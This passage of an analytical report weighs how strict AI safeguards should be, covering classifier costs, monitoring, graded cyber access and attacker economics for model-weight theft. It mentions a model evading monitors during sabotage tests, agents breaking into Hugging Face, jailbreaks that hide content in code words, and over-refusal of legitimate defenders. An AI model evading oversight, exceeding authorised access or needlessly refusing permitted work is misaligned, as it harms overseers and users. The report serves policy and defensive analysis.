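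The most demanding AI scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch would cover every developer of high-risk general-purpose models and assign tiers by risk. They expect it to give the best security and cost the industry the most.

### Which rule developers have adopted

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised to keep catastrophic risk "below acceptable levels". This has the form of a ceiling, since a model that exceeded the level could not go ahead, however profitable it was. But the company gave no number, and it said it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it set the standards, so the ceiling depended partly on that balance.

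Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the aim that, for the world at large, the benefits of the company's models exceed their costs. Each of its regular risk reports must explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

Requiring only that benefits exceed costs is a weaker test than the cost-benefit balance. Suppose model D brings benefits of $1,000 million a year. Its net benefit is $700 million with no safeguards, $910 million with standard ones and $844 million with strict ones. All three options pass, so the test can show whether to release model D but not how strict its safeguards should be. The level of protection has to come from Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its existing protections.

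Anthropic still accepts something like a ceiling in one case. If it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, so whether the promise applies now depends mainly on how close its rivals are.

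OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" suggests reducing the risk as far as possible, but "sufficiently" suggests that a smaller reduction can be enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, judges whether the safeguards are enough. It considers the model's capability, the harms the model could lead to, how well the safeguards work and the risk that other companies' models already pose.

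The cost of safeguards is not on that list, so the standard is closer to a limit on risk than to a weighing of risk against cost. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which resembles the legal test's requirement of necessity. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High models "super vague" because it does not specify how much assurance is enough.

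Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at that level for the first time and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, comes closest to an explicit ceiling. If residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures. The risks covered include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. These figures define how large a harm must be to count, but OpenAI does not say how probable such an incident may be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

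### Should there be a fixed ceiling?

A ceiling on risk protects people who gain nothing from a model, whereas a balance lets a developer expose them to more harm whenever the savings are large enough. A ceiling also needs fewer estimates, because an outsider has to check only the residual risk. Under a balance or a gross-disproportion test, the outsider also has to check what the safeguards cost, which the developer knows best and has reason to exaggerate. HSE tells its inspectors to look for inflated costs for this reason.

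A fixed ceiling on harm ignores a model's benefits as well as the cost of safeguards. Two models might each cause $20 million of harm a year even with safeguards, though one is worth $50 million to its users and the other $50 billion. A $10 million ceiling forbids both, but most people would probably want the second. A ceiling for each model also does not limit total harm. If ten developers each cause $10 million of harm, the total is $100 million.

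Another objection is that there is no agreed limit on risk. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's original policy by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), surveyed proposed limits on the frequency of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The limits ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion a year, a millionfold difference. If each accident killed exactly 1,000 people and a life were worth $10 million (an invented round figure), the limits would range from $1 million of expected harm a year to $1. The loosest limit would forbid releasing models B, C and D even with strict safeguards.

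The objection is weaker than it looks, because a developer who promises "acceptable" risk without giving a number has still chosen a level. It has kept that level to itself and can move it when a commercially important model comes close. IAPS recommends that a government body or an industry association set the standard. Britain's nuclear regulators published limits without waiting for everyone to agree, so the limits could be criticised and revised.

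Measurement is the more serious difficulty. Strict safeguards reduce model D's harm to $6 million, which is below the $10 million ceiling. But if the true harm without safeguards is $600 million instead of $300 million, the same safeguards leave $12 million, and the model should not be on the market. Estimates of real models' harm could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two, so a precise limit may give false confidence, and a developer near it will be tempted to choose the lower estimate.

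OpenAI has since proposed a limit that avoids estimating harm. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company called on 30 November 2026 for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, to be reviewed as safety measures and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a rough proxy for intelligence. This limit would also need an agreed number, and it would apply to capability itself, so better safeguards would help a developer only when the limit was next raised.

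For risks that developers can estimate at least roughly, the British combination seems the best of these rules. A public body would set a ceiling, and below it developers would have to keep adding safeguards until the next one was grossly disproportionate. At a ceiling of $10 million and a factor of 10, model A would need standard safeguards, B and D would need strict ones, and C would have to wait until its developer found better safeguards.

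## What safeguards cost and who bears the cost

A developer could avoid deciding which models are dangerous by putting its strictest safeguards on all of them. In the invented example, strict safeguards cost $150 million a year per model. On model C they avert $980 million of expected harm, at a cost of about 15 cents per dollar of harm averted. On model B they avert $98 million, at $1.53 per dollar, and on model A only $9.8 million, at about $15 per dollar. With strict safeguards on all four models, A to D, the cost plus the remaining expected harm would total about $628 million a year, compared with $320 million if each model had the option with the lowest total.

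Safeguards use computing power, block some legitimate requests by mistake, slow research, delay releases and keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems. Developers have published percentages for the first two effects. The evidence for the others is mostly dates and a few case reports.

### Classifiers

Anthropic has published both percentages for two generations of classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's answer. They generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

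Anthropic tested a very strict first version of its safeguards by offering outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively participated, and none found one in more than 3,000 hours. But this version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

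An improved version of the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, though this figure is rough because it represents only about 19 conversations.

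*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that needs much less compute. A probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces as it runs, checks every exchange with almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier that reads the question and answer together. Reading both matters because attackers had beaten the older classifiers by getting the model to answer in code, such as calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer.

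The team compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

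The refusal rate in the last row comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The classifiers ran in the background and did not block anyone.

The 3.5% figure is a share of the old classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the old classifiers still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new system adds about 0.8%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their table shows a smaller improvement on the previous generation, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The last system's lead in security is also uncertain, because testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and one more would have put it behind the two systems above it.

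Refusal rates for all traffic also understate how often classifiers refuse some users' queries. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. If chemists sent 1% of all queries and received all the mistaken refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifiers mistakenly refused 5% of the chemists' queries.

These results qualify the premise that stricter safeguards are more burdensome. The premise mostly holds at any one time, because a developer with a given classifier can catch more attacks only by refusing more harmless requests. But over a year of engineering, Anthropic's safeguards became less burdensome and apparently stronger.

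### Monitoring

OpenAI's figure is for a different kind of safeguard, which watches for harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

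OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitors, with large differences between workloads. The company did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the share were a tenth, monitoring would add 2% to the total, and if it were half, 10%.

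A spokesperson said the 20% reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. Two weeks later OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, which has similar monitoring whenever a customer's copy uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for the monitoring but gives no number.

### Slower research and later release

In August 2026 OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

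Anthropic announced a longer delay in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pre-training of its next frontier model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the time would be used to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment with human values.

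Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The figures in this example are invented. If 100 employees each cost $1 million a year, six weeks of their time costs about $12 million. If the new model would be worth $2 billion a year more to its users than the old one, a six-week delay costs those users about $230 million. That is more than a year of strict safeguards on model C would cost, so delay may be the largest cost. But better security also protects later models, so it would be unfair to count the whole cost of the delay against one model.

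### Defenders and graded access

Breaking into a computer system and testing its defences take largely the same skills, so a model that refuses attackers also refuses many defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. To measure the problem, OpenAI tested its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, on requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The model completed 1.5% of the requests.

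Under graded access, a developer offers the riskiest functions only to users it has checked. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Small teaching models would be open to anyone, research models would require registration, and frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations. They want regulators to run the scheme, which rules out open weights for the most capable models.

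OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access for users. Daybreak Blue removes the separate classifiers from general models for approved defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained for security research. Applicants for either must prove their identity, sign legal statements and accept monitoring and limits on what they do.

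On the same test of advanced requests, Daybreak Blue raised Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of the requests. Daybreak Blue is meant for work such as reviewing code and checking patches, so the test does not measure its full value, but Daybreak Blue does little for people who need to build working attacks.

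Graded access makes protection cheaper because most of the danger comes from unknown users, while a fairly small group of professionals gets most of the value from the riskiest functions. Suppose that, of the $150 million that strict safeguards cost for model C, $100 million is lost security work. The developer spends $10 million a year on vetting, and the people it approves can then do $70 million of that work. A few impostors also pass the vetting, so the share of harm that the safeguards fail to prevent rises from 2% to 2.5%.

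With graded access, the cost falls from $150 million to $90 million and the remaining harm rises from $20 million to $25 million, so their total drops from $170 million to $115 million. Each dollar of harm averted costs about 9 cents instead of 15. If the same figures applied to less dangerous models, strict safeguards would be the better choice once H exceeded about $343 million, rather than $667 million. Graded access can therefore justify stricter protection at a lower level of capability.

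The vetting has to be reliable, however. Here it saves $60 million a year, so it stops being worthwhile if impostors who pass it cause a further 6% of model C's harm. If a model were ten times as dangerous and the saving were the same, the limit would be 0.6%.

### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI used graded access for its first two models at the Critical level. It released Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in the Daybreak programme would get it first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and outside developers in the following days. But OpenAI withheld the model's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary customers and released those functions first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

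Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. They might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. When the monitor flags something in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action, but in software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI did not estimate how often these interruptions would happen.

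On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, leaving other users without it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them.

CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. They also built working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of these flaws were new. OpenAI reported 304 critical ones to Linux's maintainers, along with proposed repairs. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, put the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million, or about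 $1,300 per flaw.

OpenAI's own staff made these discoveries, so they are better evidence of what the model can do for defence than of what vetted customers have done with it. The evidence from outsiders is more limited. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested Daybreak Red models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers when they detect a fault. The chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps said that the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, took less than a day to do work that older models had failed to do in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it is unlikely to be typical.

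According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers working on defense complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

### Does the cost stay modest as capability rises?

As with model C earlier, mistaken refusals cost more on a more useful model, and so does every week of delay.

Suppose strict safeguards cost $50 million a year plus 1% of the model's benefits, and standard ones cost $10 million plus 0.2%. For a model with benefits of $10,000 million a year, the costs are $150 million and $30 million, as before. For a successor with ten times the benefits, strict safeguards would cost $1,050 million and standard ones $210 million. Strict safeguards would then be the better choice only if H were above about $4,670 million.

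If the successor's H is also ten times that of model C, or $10,000 million, strict safeguards have the lower total cost, at $1,250 million against $2,210 million for standard safeguards. If H is four times as large, standard safeguards have the lower total, at $1,010 million against $1,130 million. So when benefits grow much faster than harm, the best level of strictness can stay the same or fall as capability rises.

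Better engineering can lower these costs. If better classifiers halved the loss from strict safeguards to 0.5% of benefits, strict safeguards would cost $550 million for the successor. They would then have the lower total cost even with the smaller H, at $630 million against $1,010 million. Anthropic cut the computing costs of its classifiers by far more than half, though other costs did not fall as far. Better training can also help. OpenAI reported that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, although this does not measure friction from its cyber safeguards.

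However, developers add more safeguards as each one gets cheaper. Astra needed safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as against misuse. Monitoring may also be less effective on more capable models. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working notes that the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A developer may therefore pay more for monitoring each year and catch a smaller share of the harm.

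Safeguards against weapons of mass destruction probably burden legitimate users less than safeguards against hacking do. Few legitimate users need instructions for producing a nerve agent, and Anthropic's classifiers refuse about one query in 2,000. In security work, however, a criminal and a defender may send exactly the same request, and a classifier that checks only the request cannot tell them apart. Graded access is therefore more important for cyber capabilities.

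### Who pays and who is harmed

A developer pays for computing, staff and delay itself, but strangers suffer most of the harm from misuse. If the developer bears a share a of the cost of safeguards and a share b of the harm, it will prefer the option with the smallest value of

a × C(s) + b × H(c) × r(s)

A developer that bears a share a of the safeguard cost and a share b of the harm behaves as if the harm were b/a times its true size, because dividing its total by a does not change which option is best. Suppose it bears all of the cost and a tenth of the harm. It then treats model C's $1,000 million harm as $100 million and chooses standard safeguards, so the total for society is $230 million instead of $170 million. It treats model D's $300 million harm as $30 million and chooses no safeguards, so society loses $300 million instead of $90 million. The developer chooses strict safeguards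 for model C only if b/a is above two-thirds.

Users bear part of the cost too, which makes *a* less than 1 and reduces the error, and can even reverse it. A developer that feared a scandal but lost few customers by refusing chemists' questions might refuse too many of those questions. And when a defender uses a model to repair Firefox, everyone who uses the browser benefits, though most of them pay the model's developer nothing. A developer can therefore restrict defenders too much even while its safeguards for everyone else are too weak.

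Competition makes delay look especially expensive to a developer. If customers leave Anthropic for a rival during a six-week delay, the rival gains the revenue Anthropic loses, and the customers still have a good model. Society loses only the difference in quality between the two models. So a developer that weighs only its own gains and losses tends to delay too little.

Defenders of voluntary safeguards reply that developers bear part of the harm themselves, through their reputation, the courts and regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an example of reputation at work in hiring. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its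 mission. He has an interest in this account, but a six-week delay that no incident forced is some evidence for it. Still, reputation works best for things outsiders can see, and they cannot easily see how much harm a safeguard lets through.

Liability can make developers bear more of the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose model C's expected harm comes from a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, and its developer is worth $50 billion. Even if the courts always made the developer pay, its expected loss would be $500 million a year, half of the expected harm. Standard safeguards would cost it $130 million in total and strict ones $160 million, so it would still choose standard ones. Liability therefore works worst for the disasters that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, unless the law also requires insurance.

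A regulator can require strict safeguards of every developer, so that each loses less to its rivals by complying. OpenAI's *AI policy window* calls for mandatory national rules based on capability. Amodei wants a law against training or deploying models that cross set thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such rules might also benefit large companies by burdening smaller competitors, so a developer's support for them could reflect that advantage or a wish for more protection than it could afford alone.

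Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model in research to improve later ones. But according to Mathur, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait when acting alone.

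## How attackers' incentives change with capability

In most of the invented examples so far, a given set of safeguards lets through the same share of harm whatever model it protects. That could be true only if attackers tried equally hard against every model. Proponents of proportional protection give three reasons to expect otherwise:

1. A more capable model is worth more to someone who steals or misuses it.
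2. People spend more on an attack when the prize is larger, and groups that ignored a small prize go after a large one.
3. Any given safeguard fails more often against attackers with more money, time and skill.

If all three are right, a developer that keeps the same protection while its models improve will suffer more successful attacks, even though the protection works as it did before.

### When an attack pays

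A thief who cares only about money will attack if

p × V > K

An attack is profitable on average when pV exceeds K, where p is the probability that it succeeds, V is the value of success to the thief, and K is the cost of trying, including the risk of punishment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack costs $50 million and has a 20% chance of success. If the model is worth $100 million to the thief, the expected gain is $20 million, so the attack loses money on average. If the developer's next model is worth $1,000 million, the expected gain is $200 million, and the same attack on the same defences becomes profitable. The break-even value is K/p, or $250 million.

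To deter the thief from stealing the $1,000 million model, the developer can make the attack cost more than $200 million or cut its chance of success below 5%. It can also combine the two, for example by raising the cost to $125 million and halving the chance to 10%.

A thief can also choose how much to spend on an attack. Suppose a larger attack costs $200 million and succeeds half the time. Against a model worth $300 million, the small attack earns $10 million on average and the large one loses $50 million. Against the $1,000 million model, the small attack earns $150 million and the large one $300 million. The large attack is the better choice for any model worth more than $500 million. A developer that had tested its defences only against the small attack would expect a thief to succeed one time in five, but a thief targeting its best model would succeed one time in two.

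Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, applied this reasoning to a thief who discovers an unreported flaw in widely used software and robs one company after another with it, until somebody notices the flaw and the software's maker repairs it. To such a thief, the flaw is worth

[(1 − P_f) × ℓ − P_c × F] / P_d

In an invented example, the chance that a theft fails (P_f) is 50%, the loot from a successful theft (ℓ) is $1 million, the chance of conviction (P_c) is 2%, the punishment in dollars (F) is $5 million, and the chance that a theft exposes the flaw (P_d) is 10%. The thief makes $400,000 per theft on average and can use the flaw about ten times, so the flaw is worth $4 million. A company with only $1 million to lose could therefore face a thief who had spent $3 million finding a way in. If each theft were twice as likely to expose the flaw, the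 flaw would be worth only $2 million, even if the chance of conviction stayed the same.

Jailbreaks have similar economics. Whoever finds one can use it or sell it until the developer notices and retrains its classifiers, so faster detection makes it less valuable. Detection helps much less against theft of the weights, because the thief needs to succeed only once. The thief may still be able to use the same flaw against other companies, but the developer has already lost the weights.

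Most people online suffer no serious attack although their security is poor. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley explains that criminals who prey on two billion people must make a profit on average, so they need methods that cost almost nothing per victim, and many technically possible attacks are never profitable. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs targets whose value is both visible and concentrated in a few hands. Frontier models fit that description well, since a few companies own them and publish their test scores, so their developers may not escape attack as ordinary users do. Herley accepts that defending against every possible attack is appropriate in what he calls high-assurance settings.

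### RAND's five classes of attacker

The break-even condition does not cover who the attackers are or what they can do. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the most detailed public attempt to answer those questions. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

Some of the 38 attack methods RAND lists are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking an employee into giving up a password, or bribery. Others include eavesdropping on signals that leak from equipment, placing a spy among job applicants, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND also counts distillation, or training a new model on the answers of an existing one. It found evidence that most of the methods had been used in the real world. One of the cheaper tools was a $180 USB cable that gives an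 outsider full control of the device it plugs into.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity and described a security level to match each one.

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Some of the protection at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: ordinary commercial security products, controls on who can open the weights |
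| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: best practice throughout the company, weights only on servers, outside reviews |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with less money but more access | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: few people with access, software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
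| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states | SL5: complete isolation of the weights outside production use, tightly restricted suppliers, eight independent layers |

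Each higher class of attacker has more methods available as well as more money. The experts rated how likely a single operation from each class was to carry out each method against an average technology company with basic security. They judged eight of the 38 methods probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer that had blocked every method open to criminals could therefore still be exposed to these eight.

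RAND warns that these ratings are for one operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a hypothetical 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed about 64% of the time. So a more valuable model that attracts more attackers is less safe, even if those attackers are no more capable.

Some of the protections rely on the size of a frontier model's weights, which runs to terabytes. If hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy out, and the developer would have that long to notice. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

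RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. If stealing GPT-4 had saved a rival only the $78 million, an operation with a $10 million budget would have been worthwhile at any chance of success above about 13%. A $1 billion operation would have lost money even if it had been certain to work. An attack of that size makes sense only if the model is worth far more to a state than it cost to train, for example because it offers a lasting military or scientific lead. If such models are the most capable ones, this supports reserving the highest security for them.

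### Why the top level was out of reach

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. AI companies sell access to their models online, so they cannot simply take the models offline.

At SL5 a developer would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when using them to serve customers. For that use, RAND recommended developing a new kind of device, similar to the sealed hardware banks use for cryptographic keys, that would run the model without ever revealing its weights. Staff would work with the weights only under supervision, and all software and hardware would come from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND expected some of the work to take years and thought companies would probably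 need help from the national security community.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the measures listed for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The descriptions of SL4 and SL5 are therefore much less certain than those of the lower levels.

RAND did not decide which models need which security level. A developer can accept the scale and still choose SL2 for a frontier model if it thinks no serious attacker is interested in it.

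### What has changed since 2024

AI has probably made attacks cheaper. In an example of how people usually estimate the cost of an attack, RAND supposed that a flaw allowing remote control of the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. OpenAI's 2026 work on Linux cost about $1,300 for each flaw that its model could exploit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a remote attack on a browser is worth much more than most operating system flaws. But a group with $1 million can probably find more ways into a company now than it could when RAND drew up its classes. In the break-even condition, rising capability therefore raises V for the best models and lowers K for attacks on all models.

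RAND has since extended the framework beyond weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It keeps the five attacker classes with the same budgets, lists 44 methods of attack, and describes five security levels for insights in addition to the five for weights.

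Insights are harder to protect because they are small and scattered. They exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and a thief can learn an important one by overhearing a phone call or glancing at a laptop in a café. The 20 experts who contributed considered human sources the most serious threat. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees. An internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can also reveal a secret to an employee who shouldn't know it.

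The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have the complete picture. At the top two levels, this could mean using shielded rooms, vetting staff to government standards, and restricting researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may need government support.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while stolen algorithmic insights are useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to apply them. But that thief can apply them to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms roughly triple AI developers' effective computing power each year. At that rate, a rival that was a year behind and stole all of the leader's new techniques could train as if it had about three times as much hardware.

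A rule that ties security to a model's dangerous capabilities can leave valuable insights lightly guarded, because an insight may first appear in a small experimental model that cannot help anyone do harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection and do not try to measure the loss from a particular theft.

### How Anthropic chooses the attacker

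Anthropic's current policy links a model's capability to the kind of attacker its security should address, a link that RAND left open. At the lowest threshold, for models that help people with basic training make known weapons, the policy recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of the outside software that employees install. At the thresholds for new chemical or biological weapons and for automated research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

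The security level required at those two thresholds depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If two countries both enforced the recommended safeguards on their developers, Anthropic would not expect those developers to defend their weights against each other. The reasoning seems to be that theft would add little danger if the thief had to guard the stolen copy as carefully as the owner. A treaty could then replace part of the security, provided that in each country both the companies and the intelligence services complied.

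For automated research, the choice of SL4 is hard to reconcile with this criterion. Anthropic wants developers to show that even groups backed by top-tier states could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. SL4 is meant to withstand these states' standard operations, and the strongest states can run more than 100 of those a year. But a model that could automate AI research is an obvious target for one of their few top-priority operations, which are classed as OC5. SL4 is therefore enough only if every state capable of such an operation has joined a credible regime or has some other reason not to try.

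SL4 is only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic has still firmly committed only to ASL-3, and in 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard covers.

### Attackers who do not count the cost

Deterrence works on people who expect to lose money. Schechter and Smith assumed that thieves behave this way but treated terrorists separately, because terrorists gain from the damage itself and may believe they have little to lose if caught.

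States are a more difficult case because, as RAND points out, they reuse tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them far less than building the ability from nothing. In the invented example, if $40 million of the $50 million had gone on tools that the attacker already owned for other purposes, the attack would cost only another $10 million. It would then be worthwhile for any model worth more than $50 million, including the $100 million model that was safe from the ordinary thief.

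But even a rich state has a limited number of its best people, and RAND says that the strongest states carry out top-priority operations infrequently. A state has to choose whether to use these people against a model or against other targets, such as foreign weapons programmes and government secrets. This suggests that a model's capability still affects how hard states try, though a developer cannot count on high costs to deter them and needs defences that would withstand their attacks.

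### Valuable models that are not dangerous

A thief may want a model for reasons unrelated to harm. A model that is excellent at designing advertisements could be worth a great deal to a competitor, but stealing it would endanger nobody. Proportional protection would require little security for such a model, and the developer's interest in protecting its property would motivate any further security. RAND notes that there has always been a commercial motive to secure AI models.

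The difficulty arises when a model is both commercially valuable and somewhat dangerous. Suppose two models would each cause $100 million of harm a year in the wrong hands. One is a specialised biology tool worth $100 million to a thief, and the other is a general assistant worth $1 billion. With the costs used earlier, nobody motivated by money would attack the biology tool, while the assistant would face the larger attack and lose its weights half the time. The assistant therefore needs much better security, even though its dangerous capability is the same.

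Someone who steals a model for commercial reasons may not intend any harm, but the copy can leak again to someone less scrupulous. Security should therefore take into account everything that makes a model worth stealing, while the harm that could follow determines how much it is worth spending to prevent the theft. A policy based only on dangerous capabilities leaves out other reasons to steal a model, such as its commercial value.

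### Theft is permanent

When a developer discovers a jailbreak, it can retrain its classifiers and close the accounts involved, but it has no comparable remedy for stolen weights. The thief can run them indefinitely on suitable hardware, and RAND estimated in 2024 that running a large model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

A thief can also improve a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that many techniques for improving a finished model are cheap and straightforward, so small teams could use them to strengthen publicly available models. The same techniques would work on a stolen one. If, for illustration, a stolen model added $100 million of harm in its first year and its holder's improvements raised the annual harm by half each year, the total over three years would be $475 million.

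The total could also grow more slowly, because newer models will make the stolen one less special and possible victims will improve their defences. If the added harm halved every year instead, the total over three years would be $175 million. In both cases, a developer that compares the cost of security with one year of harm from the model as it is now will spend too little.

A developer may also not know that someone has stolen a model whose dangers it has only just begun to measure. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

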